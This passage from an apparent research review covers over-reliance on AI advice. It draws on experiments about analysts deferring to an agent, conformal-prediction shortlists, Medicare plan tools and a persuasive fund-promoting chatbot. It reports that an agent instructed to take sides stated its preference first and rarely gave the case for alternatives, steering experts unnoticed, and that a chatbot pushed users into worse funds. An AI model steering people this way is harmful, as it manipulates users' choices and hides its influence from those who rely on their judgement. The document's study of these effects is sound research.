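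On the four analytical decisions, participants chose their agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. The results would look the same if the agent had made 72 per cent of the decisions and the participants had made the other 28 per cent independently, agreeing with the agent by chance on half of those.

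The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier decisions shape the estimate on which the recommendation depends. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

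Just over half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness does not explain this. People usually justify a choice by giving their reasons without saying where they got them, so some participants may have known that the agent had influenced them, but a manager reading their explanations would have had little sign of it.

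Experts may also sincerely misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. These prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it.

Anthropic's agent could influence participants' decisions without deceiving them. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, on 77 per cent of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. On 39 per cent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

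The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues has several limits. The researchers instructed the agent to take sides, used only one task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience of analysis. They knew the methods but not farming, and an economist who had worked on farm subsidies for twenty years might well have resisted the agent's influence. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly value-neutral and had relatively low stakes, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters more to them.

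### Why deference matters without a correct answer

In Anthropic's trial, both options in each decision were defensible, so r and o have no meaning and following the agent was never a mistake in itself. But the combination of choices could determine whether the cooperative kept its programme.

The problem grows when many people use the same agent. Suppose five teams face a decision with two equally popular options. If they work independently, all five will pick the same option about 6 per cent of the time. If their agents all favour the same option and each team follows its agent 86 per cent of the time, all five will pick that option 47 per cent of the time. An outsider could easily mistake their agreement for five independent confirmations. This can happen even if nobody instructs the agents to favour an option. In Anthropic's trial runs without such instructions, the agent chose the same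 five options 91 per cent of the time.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams of human researchers analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs about the subject were a major reason their results differed. Because those beliefs varied from person to person, the disagreement showed readers that the answer depended on the analyst. But when two AI agents were given an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates hardly changed.

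An expert's signature on a recommendation normally counts as evidence that the expert judged it independently. If the expert adopted an AI agent's choices without considering alternatives, the signature is worth less, however good the choices are.

### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to study how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. They all answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know.

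The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice but not how often AI gives it. Stronger models got the hardest question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

In some versions, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Participants had to ask for the AI's advice in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically.

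| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
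| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With access to AI, people almost never declined to answer, but they got some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly alone. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 40 to 87 per cent. Participants were nevertheless much more confident with AI. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

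People were more careful when money was at stake, but still not careful enough. Under the third experiment's payment rule, an average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it is better to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If the AI had been right 80 per cent of the time, participants would have done well to ask it and answer nearly every question. They may have trusted it because other AI tools had been useful to them. People who can't tell which subjects an AI is unreliable on will be confidently wrong on some of them. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people say "I don't know" more often when they have reason to think that an AI is unreliable on the subject.

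### Giving up money because of a prediction

AI can affect a choice even when it offers no advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take only box B or both boxes, A and B. Box A always held $1. The experimenters said that an AI had already predicted the participant's choice, and that box B held $3 if the AI had predicted "only B" and nothing if it had predicted "both".

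| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only B, whatever the AI predicted. But a participant might treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they trust the prediction completely, they expect $3 from taking only B and $1 from taking both.

In the first experiment, 41 per cent of participants took only B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, the figures were about 44 and 15 per cent. Across both experiments, the supposed prediction, which no AI had actually made, multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39.

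Giving up the dollar reduced average earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent. The range is wide because the dollar was all a participant could win if B was empty, but only a quarter of the $4 available if B was full.

Naito and Shirado think taking only B may be rational, since some philosophers defend treating one's own choice as evidence. But most participants didn't trust the AI enough for that reasoning to favour taking only B. If the AI is right with probability p, a person who reasons this way expects 3p dollars from taking only B and 1 + 3(1 − p) from taking both, so taking only B is better if p is above two-thirds. In the second experiment, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who took only B gave similar estimates to those who took both.

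Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In hypothetical scenarios about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work, people gave up a sure benefit in 27 per cent of cases after an AI's prediction, 37 per cent after a human expert's and 11 per cent with no prediction. The effect can also persist after bad experiences. When the supposed AI predicted "both" five times in a row, people who took only B got nothing each time, yet 31 per cent still did so in the last round. The reward for an everyday choice rarely depends on a prediction about the person choosing, so the experiments show that this kind of influence is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

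### Remedies for over-reliance

Some systems avoid the problem by limiting which options a person can choose, as the next section explains. Other remedies leave all the options open and are meant to help people judge the advice.

An explanation improves decisions if it raises r more than o, adjusted for how often the advice is right. If it makes all advice equally convincing, the person at best matches the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Explanations probably work better when people can check them. In Microsoft's trial, they helped make the analysts more efficient, and an analyst can check a claim that an email comes from a suspicious address. The arguments in Anthropic's trial were also honest, but they supported only one of two defensible options, so checking them would not have revealed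 the case for the other.

**Feedback.** Berger and colleagues' results suggest that explanations help when people also find out which advice was right. The idea is promising, but the evidence so far is only correlational. Feedback also requires quick, clear outcomes, which much of a bail judge's work doesn't provide. Where outcomes are slow, people could practise on old cases with known answers before they use the AI on new ones.

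**Incentives.** The "I don't know" experiments allow a rough estimate of how much incentives help. When an AI is always wrong, the formula for accuracy reduces to the person's own accuracy multiplied by (1 − o). Without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent when people had access to AI, which implies that they adopted about two-thirds of the wrong advice on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. With money at stake, the same calculation gives between 41 and 48 per cent, depending on the experiment, and participants asked for advice less often. Incentives that make people warier might also lead them to reject correct advice from a good adviser, but experiments in which the AI is nearly always wrong cannot measure this.

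People can write down their own answer before they see the advice. The only direct evidence here, from Anthropic's trial, is discouraging. Participants who had already taken a position switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. That is less often than participants followed the agent overall, but the researchers did not assign people to decide first, and those who did may have been more experienced or more stubborn.

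A recorded answer is useful even if the person later changes it, because it shows where the person and the AI disagreed. It can also help show when to prefer the person's answer. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent of the time on the half of the questions where they feel sure and 50 per cent on the rest. If they keep their own answer when sure and otherwise take the advice of an AI that is right on 80 per cent of both kinds of question, they will score 85 per cent. They do better than the AI because they know when their own answers are reliable, and they don't need to know when the AI's are. This depends on judging their confidence before they see the advice, because in the film experiments even wrong advice raised confidence sharply. Deciding first takes time, but it gives people practice, which may slow the loss of skill discussed later.

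Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could point out each decision as it arises, give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner proposes putting such requests in an agent's standing instructions. Nobody tested these ideas in the trial, but they address a problem that arose there, since participants often didn't ask about alternatives and the agent seldom raised them. In data analysis, an agent can also carry out the alternatives. The four analytical decisions in the farm study allow only 16 combinations. If 15 of them favour expanding the programme, the choice between them hardly matters, but if they split evenly between expanding and ending it, the cooperative needs to know that before anyone makes a recommendation.

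## Restricting people to a shortlist made by AI

People who are free to ignore an AI's advice often follow it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. One way around this is to have the AI draw up a shortlist for people to choose from. In a strict system, they have to choose from the shortlist, while in a lenient one they can also choose outside it. Comparing the two is the most direct test of whether restricting choice improves decisions.

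### How conformal prediction builds a shortlist

Most of these systems use conformal prediction, a method that builds a shortlist containing the correct answer at a chosen rate. Researchers call the shortlist a prediction set. The method starts from a classifier, which is software that gives each possible answer a probability. These probabilities are often unreliable, so the method checks them against cases with known answers. It has four steps:

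1. Give each possible answer y to a case x the score s(x, y) = 1 − f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the classifier's probability for that answer. Implausible answers get high scores.
2. Collect n cases with known answers that played no part in training the classifier. This is the calibration set. Work out the score of the correct answer in each case.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
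4. For each new case, put every answer with a score of q or less on the shortlist: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With 99 calibration photos and an α of 10 per cent, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the shortlist for a new photo contains every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent. A photo rated 97 per cent truck gets only the label "truck". A photo rated 50 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog and 12 per cent bear gets "cat" and "dog".

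The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. It holds if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so that the order in which they arrived makes no difference. The score of the new photo's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although the lists will be longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in tests on screening for eye disease, conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target even for a model whose uncorrected sets hardly ever contained the correct answer.

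The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set may fall short of the target. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, the true coverage will be between about 87 and 93 per cent two-thirds of the time. With 9,999 cases, the range shrinks to between 89.7 and 90.3 per cent. This is why *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the method is valuable only when the calibration set is large enough.

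The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases. If 900 easy cases have 98 per cent coverage and 100 hard ones have 18 per cent, overall coverage is 90 per cent. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a method for labelling organs in CT scans. The method met its overall coverage target but listed two or more labels for only 10 of 17,778 scans. Its coverage was too low on the hard scans, where doctors would most need alternatives.

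### Short lists and long lists

In a strict system, the person's accuracy is the share of cases in which the list contains the correct answer, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the person picks it. Raising α shortens the lists, which makes picking easier but leaves out the correct answer more often.

In the following invented example, a person working alone gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and a classifier gets 760 right. The last column counts the cases the person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system because the list omits the correct answer.

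| List | Contains the correct answer | Person picks it | Total right | Right alone, wrong with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 760 | 100% | 760 | 130 |
| Short | 950 | 84% | 798 | 20 |
| Long | 980 | 75% | 735 | 8 |
| Every option | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 0 |

The classifier makes the decision if the list contains only its top answer, and the person decides alone if the list contains every option. A list of intermediate length can lead to better decisions than either, without the person having to judge when to trust the AI. But they need to be good at telling apart the answers that the classifier confuses. With the short list, they need to pick correctly in 80 per cent of the 950 cases to match the classifier.

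The shortlist corrects 118 of the person's mistakes and causes 20 new ones, for a net gain of 98 correct answers. Those 20 cases, 2 per cent of the total, are the system's counterfactual harm.

### Strict and lenient systems compared

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both kinds of system on 2,751 people recruited online. Participants said which of 16 things, such as a chair, a boat or a bear, each distorted photo showed. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier 84.8 per cent.

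The researchers used a calibration set of 120 photos and collected 194,407 answers, covering every set of labels that the classifier could produce for each photo. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them pick any other label.

The strict system gave higher accuracy at every competitive value of α. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* lists this study among those in which people restricted to a set did better than both unaided people and the classifier.

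The result is less surprising given that leaving the shortlist can help in far fewer cases than it can harm. In the invented example, it can help in at most 20 of the cases where the list omits the right answer, because the person would get the other 30 wrong anyway. But they would pick correctly from the list in 798 cases. If they leave it and choose wrongly in more than 20 of those, or about 2.5 per cent, they do worse overall.

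Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a similar imbalance. With the lenient system, participants missed the correct answer when it was in the set more often than they found it when it was outside the set. This does not fully explain the result, because some of those who missed an answer in the set would also have missed it under the strict system.

To find the best α efficiently, the researchers assumed counterfactual monotonicity, meaning that a person who picks the correct answer from a longer set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it. One answer therefore gives information about many settings. If someone correctly picks "bear" from a set of five labels, they would have succeeded with any shorter set that included "bear" and failed with any that left it out. If they overlook "bear" in the set of five, they would also have overlooked it in any longer set.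 By testing the middle setting each time, the researchers can cover all 120 possible settings with about seven answers.

Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a photo can't judge it again as if it were new. Researchers can check a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, which is that people are on average at least as likely to pick the correct answer from a shorter set that contains it as from a longer one. The data supported this for all but the easiest photos, which people almost always got right. This claim is more modest than choice overload, because removing wrong answers leaves fewer ways to make a mistake, even for someone who likes having many options.

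The stronger assumption could still fail, for instance if a short list led someone to look less carefully. The researchers tested how much this would matter by scrambling their data to create violations across all the photos. Their search still found a setting with a success rate only 3.8 per cent below the best available.

### Lists whose length carries information

Unlike a list that always contains three options, a conformal set is longer when the classifier is less certain, so people can tell from its length that a case is hard. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of list in a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants could answer outside the list, so the trial measures the value of a shortlist as advice rather than as a restriction.

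In the first of three tasks, participants saw a photo of a household object, taken from an odd angle, for about a fifth of a second and named it. In the second, they identified the emotion in a Reddit comment. In the third, they classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence as, for example, a company or a sports team. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both would contain the correct answer about equally often.

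The effects in the last two columns are differences in accuracy, given as Cohen's d.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average size of conformal set | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The conformal sets did not reliably save time, however, and made people clearly faster only at classifying names.

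Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Such a set is a recommendation that appears only when the model is confident, so part of the benefit comes from showing people when to follow the AI. A follow-up test on emotions used longer sets, which averaged 2.77 labels and contained a single answer less often. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent with these sets, compared with 59.1 per cent with the original sets and 55.4 per cent with lists of three.

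The model alone still did better than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it beat them by about eight percentage points. Participants could have matched it by always choosing its top answer, but the researchers did not show them which answer that was. Participants also chose answers outside the list about as often as they had been told the list would omit the correct answer, which was 8 per cent of the time for emotions. Someone who can't tell which lists omit the correct answer would do better to always choose from the list, because any given list is much more likely to contain the answer than to omit it.

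People with conformal sets also tended to do worse than unaided people on objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets. Results can therefore improve on average even when they get worse for particular kinds of case.

### Restricting a series of moves

Unlike choosing a label, many decisions change the options available later. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tests a strict system in a game about fighting a wildfire. The map is a grid of 100 tiles, some already burning. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles. A burning tile that the player leaves alone burns out after three turns. The aim is to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible.

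The researchers first trained an AI on 150,000 games to estimate the value of putting out each burning tile. The system rescales these values so that the best move scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then keeps every move that scores within ε of the best:

keep move a if v(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where v(a) is the rescaled value and W is a small random boost. Suppose four moves score 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0. Ignoring the boost, an ε of 0.10 keeps the first two moves and an ε of 0.15 keeps the first three. At 0 only the best move remains, so the AI in effect plays the game, and at 1 the player can choose any burning tile. With the same ε, players have more freedom when several moves are almost equally good.

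Unlike conformal prediction, this rule carries no guarantee that the list contains the best move. It relies on finding a good value of ε by watching people play. The random boost makes the search practical. Without it, a tiny change in ε could abruptly add or remove a move, whereas with it only the probability of including the move changes. The researchers prove that a player's average reward R therefore changes gradually:

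|R(ε) − R(ε′)| ≤ L · |ε − ε′|,

where L is a constant. The search uses this to rule out whole ranges of ε after testing one value in each. Suppose L is 50, and players lose 40 tiles on average when ε is 0.25 and 60 when it is 0.75. No value between 0.5 and 1 is more than 0.25 away from 0.75, so none can reduce the loss below 60 − 12.5 = 47.5 tiles. The search discards that range, splits the remaining one in half and tests again with more games. The actual rule also allows for chance variation in the results.

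In the experiment, 1,600 participants each played ten games. The best values of ε were between about 0.08 and 0.12. Players restricted in this way earned 29.65 per cent more reward than people playing freely and 2.31 per cent more than the AI. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these figures describe reductions in damage. For every 100 tiles lost by people playing freely, the AI lost about 72 and the restricted players about 70. Letting the AI play alone would therefore have achieved most of the improvement over unaided people.

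The difference between restricted players and the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers identified the best range of ε from the same games, which may exaggerate a small advantage. They also did not test a lenient version that highlighted the good moves but left the others available. The results show that people can improve on a stronger AI's performance when their options are limited, but not that restricting people works better than advising them.

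### Counterfactual harm

A system that improves average accuracy can still make some decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure how often this happens. If ŷ is the answer a person gives alone and y is the correct answer, then under counterfactual monotonicity the harm is

H = P(ŷ = y and y ∉ C(x)).

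This is the probability that the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the correct answer. Cases where the set contains the correct answer don't count, because the assumption implies that anyone who would have found it among all the options will also find it in the set. A hospital could therefore estimate the harm before introducing a system, using only its doctors' unaided diagnoses of cases with known answers.

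With only the weaker, testable assumption, the formula gives the minimum harm. The maximum also includes every case in which the shortlist contains the correct answer but the person alone would be wrong. In the invented example, the shortlist contains the correct answer in 950 cases, of which the person alone gets 680 right and 270 wrong. On average, the shortlist can't increase the number of errors in these cases, but it could turn up to 270 right answers into wrong ones while correcting at least as many others. The harm could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 29 per cent. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is often large.

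They also show how to keep the harm below a chosen limit. Let k be the number of harmed cases in a calibration set of n. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, expected harm stays within the limit when the designer uses lists long enough that

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With a limit of 1 per cent, up to nine cases can be harmed in a calibration set of 999, but none in a set of 99. A small calibration set therefore forces the system to use longer lists than it may need.

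Straitouri and colleagues tested this method on the distorted photos with five classifiers, using simulated choices for all five and also real people's choices from the sets for one. Every system that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent. The invented example has the same trade-off between harm and accuracy. Replacing the short list with the long one reduces harmed cases from 20 to 8, but it also reduces the total number of correct answers from 798 to 735.

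Ordinary advice causes this kind of harm too. In the previous section's example, where a person was right 70 per cent of the time and an AI 80 per cent, someone who adopted half of the wrong advice would get 7 per cent of questions wrong that they would have got right alone. This harm is hard to control because it depends on how people respond to the advice, whereas a strict system's harm depends mainly on the length of its lists, which the designer chooses.

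Limiting the number of harmed cases does not limit how serious they are, because the measure counts missing a cancer the same as confusing two harmless rashes. The measure is also an average, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that some groups of people may be harmed more than others.

In another design, the person proposes answers first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the AI build the prediction set together, balancing the risk of harm against the benefit of adding answers that the person missed. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the AI refines the person's set under two requirements. It should rarely remove the correct answer if the person included it, and usually add it if the person did not. The final set should be as small as these requirements allow.

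This gives the person's own ideas some protection, unlike a strict system built by the AI alone. But that protection is harder to guarantee when the person and the AI exchange proposals several times, because the AI's first set influences what the person proposes next. Data collected beforehand may then no longer describe how the person behaves.

### When picking the right answer is not the whole decision

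All the experiments so far scored people against a clear standard, such as the correct label or the number of tiles saved. Conformal prediction also needs cases with known answers for calibration. A shop could calibrate its shortlists on what customers bought, but the lists would then reliably contain what similar customers had bought, which may not be what would have suited those customers best. Those purchases would also reflect the shop's earlier rankings. A court could calibrate predictions of crime only on defendants whom judges had released.

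Even where a correct answer exists, it may be unclear how to use a prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set does not show which of its members are more likely. Suppose a doctor initially gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a set with 95 per cent coverage that contains only B and C. The doctor could respond in several ways:

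- Keep the relative odds of B and C and give A the remaining 5 per cent. B then has a probability of about 63 per cent and C about 32 per cent.
- Rule out A and treat B and C as equally likely.
- Ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst result, if the patient has B or C, is least bad.

These can lead to different treatments. The first misreads how the software builds sets, although it looks like careful reasoning. The 95 per cent is an average over all sets and may not apply to this one. A doctor could do better by knowing how often patients given this set turned out to have each disease, but few doctors would have that information.

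Hullman and colleagues discuss a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the third approach is best for people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes. Suppose a set contains psoriasis and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Ordering a biopsy loses 5 points either way, and treating melanoma as psoriasis loses 100. A cautious doctor orders the biopsy. A doctor who wants to lose the fewest points on average should order it only if the probability of melanoma is above 5 per cent, and the set does not include that probability.

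Accuracy scores do not measure these drawbacks. A strict system that makes the doctor choose a diagnosis could raise accuracy and still rule out gathering more information when that would be the most useful action.

### Shortlists in medicine

The strict systems above were tested on members of the public, but some studies have tested shortlists with medical professionals. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) found that sets of possible diagnoses made cardiologists more accurate at reading recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The benefit was clearest for complex cases (d = 0.53) and for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). Straitouri and colleagues also cite a study in which a Google tool for diagnosing skin conditions improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. These results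 support giving professionals shortlists but do not show that professionals should have to stay within them.

A shortlist can also reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that across four cancer classification tasks, the conformal set contained the correct label in 79.7 per cent of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. For one patient with breast cancer, the set contained three labels that differed on a feature relevant to treatment, which showed that the patient needed another test.

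Other recent studies show that a list can reliably include the correct answer without being useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with labels from several experts for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often added unlikely ones. Language models may have the opposite weakness. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a study by Succi and colleagues in which the models were often much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open.

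For written reports, someone must also define what counts as correct. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) examines sets of AI-written reports on chest X-rays, each of which should include at least one acceptable report. A common automatic measure of quality did not agree with radiologists' ratings of the reports. A guarantee based on that measure could therefore hold even if radiologists rejected every report in the set.

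Guarantees about rare, serious mistakes need a lot of data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. It certified a 5 per cent limit for two of them but could not certify a 1 per cent limit for any, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if no errors had been observed. By a standard calculation, it takes about 300 severe cases with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and more if researchers test several claims at once.

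### Losing the power to overrule

Participants in the photo experiment had the same picture as the classifier, and players in the wildfire game had the same map as the AI. But professionals often have information that the software lacks. For example, a patient may mention a recent trip abroad. Hullman and colleagues stress that a guarantee based on the model's information may not hold for a person who knows more.

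Such knowledge could make lenient systems better than strict ones. In the invented example, the person using the lenient system could solve at most 20 of the 50 cases in which the short list omitted the correct answer. If extra information let the person recognise and solve 45 of them, without leaving the list by mistake in other cases, the total would rise from 798 to 843. The strict system would stay at 798 however much the person knew. Whether to bind professionals to a list therefore depends on how often they have useful private information and how well they recognise when it matters, neither of which can be determined from the photo experiment.

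A strict system also changes who is responsible for mistakes. At an α of 5 per cent, the correct diagnosis is missing from the shortlist for up to about one patient in twenty, and even a doctor who recognises this must then give a wrong one. Whoever sets α has accepted those errors in advance. A later section covers whether people lose something of value when they can't choose an option, even one they would have been wrong to choose.

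*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* proposed strict systems of this kind and compares them with the automatic controls that restrict pilots in normal flight. It accepts that experts may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. But an off switch makes the system partly lenient, so the switch helps only if people use it rarely and for good reasons. A hospital could let doctors leave the list only when a colleague agrees. This would discourage them from leaving on a hunch while still letting them use what they know. The photo experiment did not test such a rule, since its participants could leave the lenient list just by choosing "Other".

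## Trials of recommendations in insurance, work, courts and personal life

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had agreed to take advice from an aid and lost little by choosing badly. Field trials test recommendations on people choosing their own insurance, looking for work or deciding whether a defendant must pay bail. They can also show who uses an aid when it is optional, and whether people who follow its advice end up better off.

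### Choosing a drug plan

Older Americans who want prescription drug cover through Medicare, the public health insurance programme, choose from more than 20 private plans and can switch once a year. The cheapest plan depends on which drugs a person takes, so comparing plans is hard work. Only about 10 per cent switch in a typical year.

In late 2016, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested an online tool for this choice. They wrote to 29,451 patients of a large medical group in California, of whom 1,185 joined the trial, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

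- 384 people received links to public resources, such as Medicare's own plan finder.
- 391 people could use a tool that imported their prescriptions from their medical records. It listed what each plan would cost them in total and the government's star rating of its quality.
- 410 people could use the same tool with a score out of 100 for each plan. It labelled the top three plans "recommended for you".

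The score combined the cost and the star rating, so it added no new facts. Both versions listed the plans in order of score, so the order can't explain why one version had more effect. About 80 per cent of the people who could use a tool did.

In the group given only links, 28 per cent switched plans. The tool with recommendations raised that share by 8 percentage points, while the tool without them raised it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. People offered recommendations also chose plans that cut their expected costs by an average of $94 more than the links group's choices did. The extra saving from the tool without recommendations was about half as large and could also be due to chance.

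The recommendations raised the share of people who spent more than an hour choosing, from 75 to 83 per cent, and the share who were very satisfied with the process, from 39 to 47 per cent.

The tool's designers defined a good plan as one with a low expected cost and a high star rating. They calculated the savings from the drugs each person was already taking, so the figures don't account for anyone who later needed a drug that the cheaper plan covered badly. Some people may also have had good reasons to pay more for an insurer they trusted.

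Bundorf and colleagues modelled the value of a plan to a person as a weighted sum of its cost, star rating and brand. Information can correct people's beliefs about these features, while a recommendation can also change how much weight they give each one. People who saw scores chose as if an extra star were worth $257 less to them than to people who saw only the information, and they also gave less weight to brands. Some of the savings therefore came from people adopting the tool's weights. This helped them if they had no clear idea what a star was worth, but not if they had good reasons to care about quality.

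### Who chooses to use an aid

Only 4 per cent of the patients Bundorf and colleagues invited joined the trial. Those who joined tended to be younger, richer and more active online than the rest, even though most of the patients invited lived in a wealthy area.

Participants who were offered recommendations could still choose whether to use the tool. Those who used it were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who did not. In the randomised comparison, the tool itself accounted for only 10 of those points. The other 17 arose because the people who used it were already keener to switch. A company that compared only users with non-users would therefore estimate its tool's effect at nearly three times the true size.

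The researchers also used machine learning to predict how strongly each invited person would respond to the tool, from characteristics such as age, income and health. Those with the largest predicted responses were the least likely to join. The predictions are rough, and the trial was too small to rule out that everyone would respond equally. But if the predictions are right, an optional tool mostly reaches people who need it less. SIEPR's *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?* gives a potential saving of up to $680 million if Medicare offered the tool widely, which would be hard to achieve if the people with the most to gain ignored it.

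### A chatbot with a fund to promote

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested the effect of a chatbot that favours one option, unlike the Medicare tool, which had no reason to favour a particular insurer. Participants in this online experiment at the University of Bayreuth set up a savings plan and chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Only experimental payments were at stake, but one fund was the correct choice.

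Each fund charged a fixed fee, β, on every purchase and took a share, α, of the final value. For someone who invests x in each period, the final value is

(x − β)(1 − α) × G,

where G depends on the index and is the same for both funds. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 10 per cent at the end, and fund B charges $5 and 4 per cent. With $50 per period, A is better, because 49 × 0.90 = 44.1 and 45 × 0.96 = 43.2. With $100, B is better, at 91.2 compared with 89.1. The better fund pays more however the market performs, so a person's attitude to risk makes no difference.

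The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, promoted one of two funds, chosen at random. Compared with people who had no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. If a chatbot promoted each fund half the time, slightly fewer people would therefore choose correctly than with no advice.

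The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. This fits the finding by Salvi and colleagues that "Sponsored" labels barely protected readers from a persuasive chatbot. Human advisers without financial training, who earned a commission if the investor chose their fund, had less influence. The bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisers had more influence than the untrained advisers but less than the chatbot.

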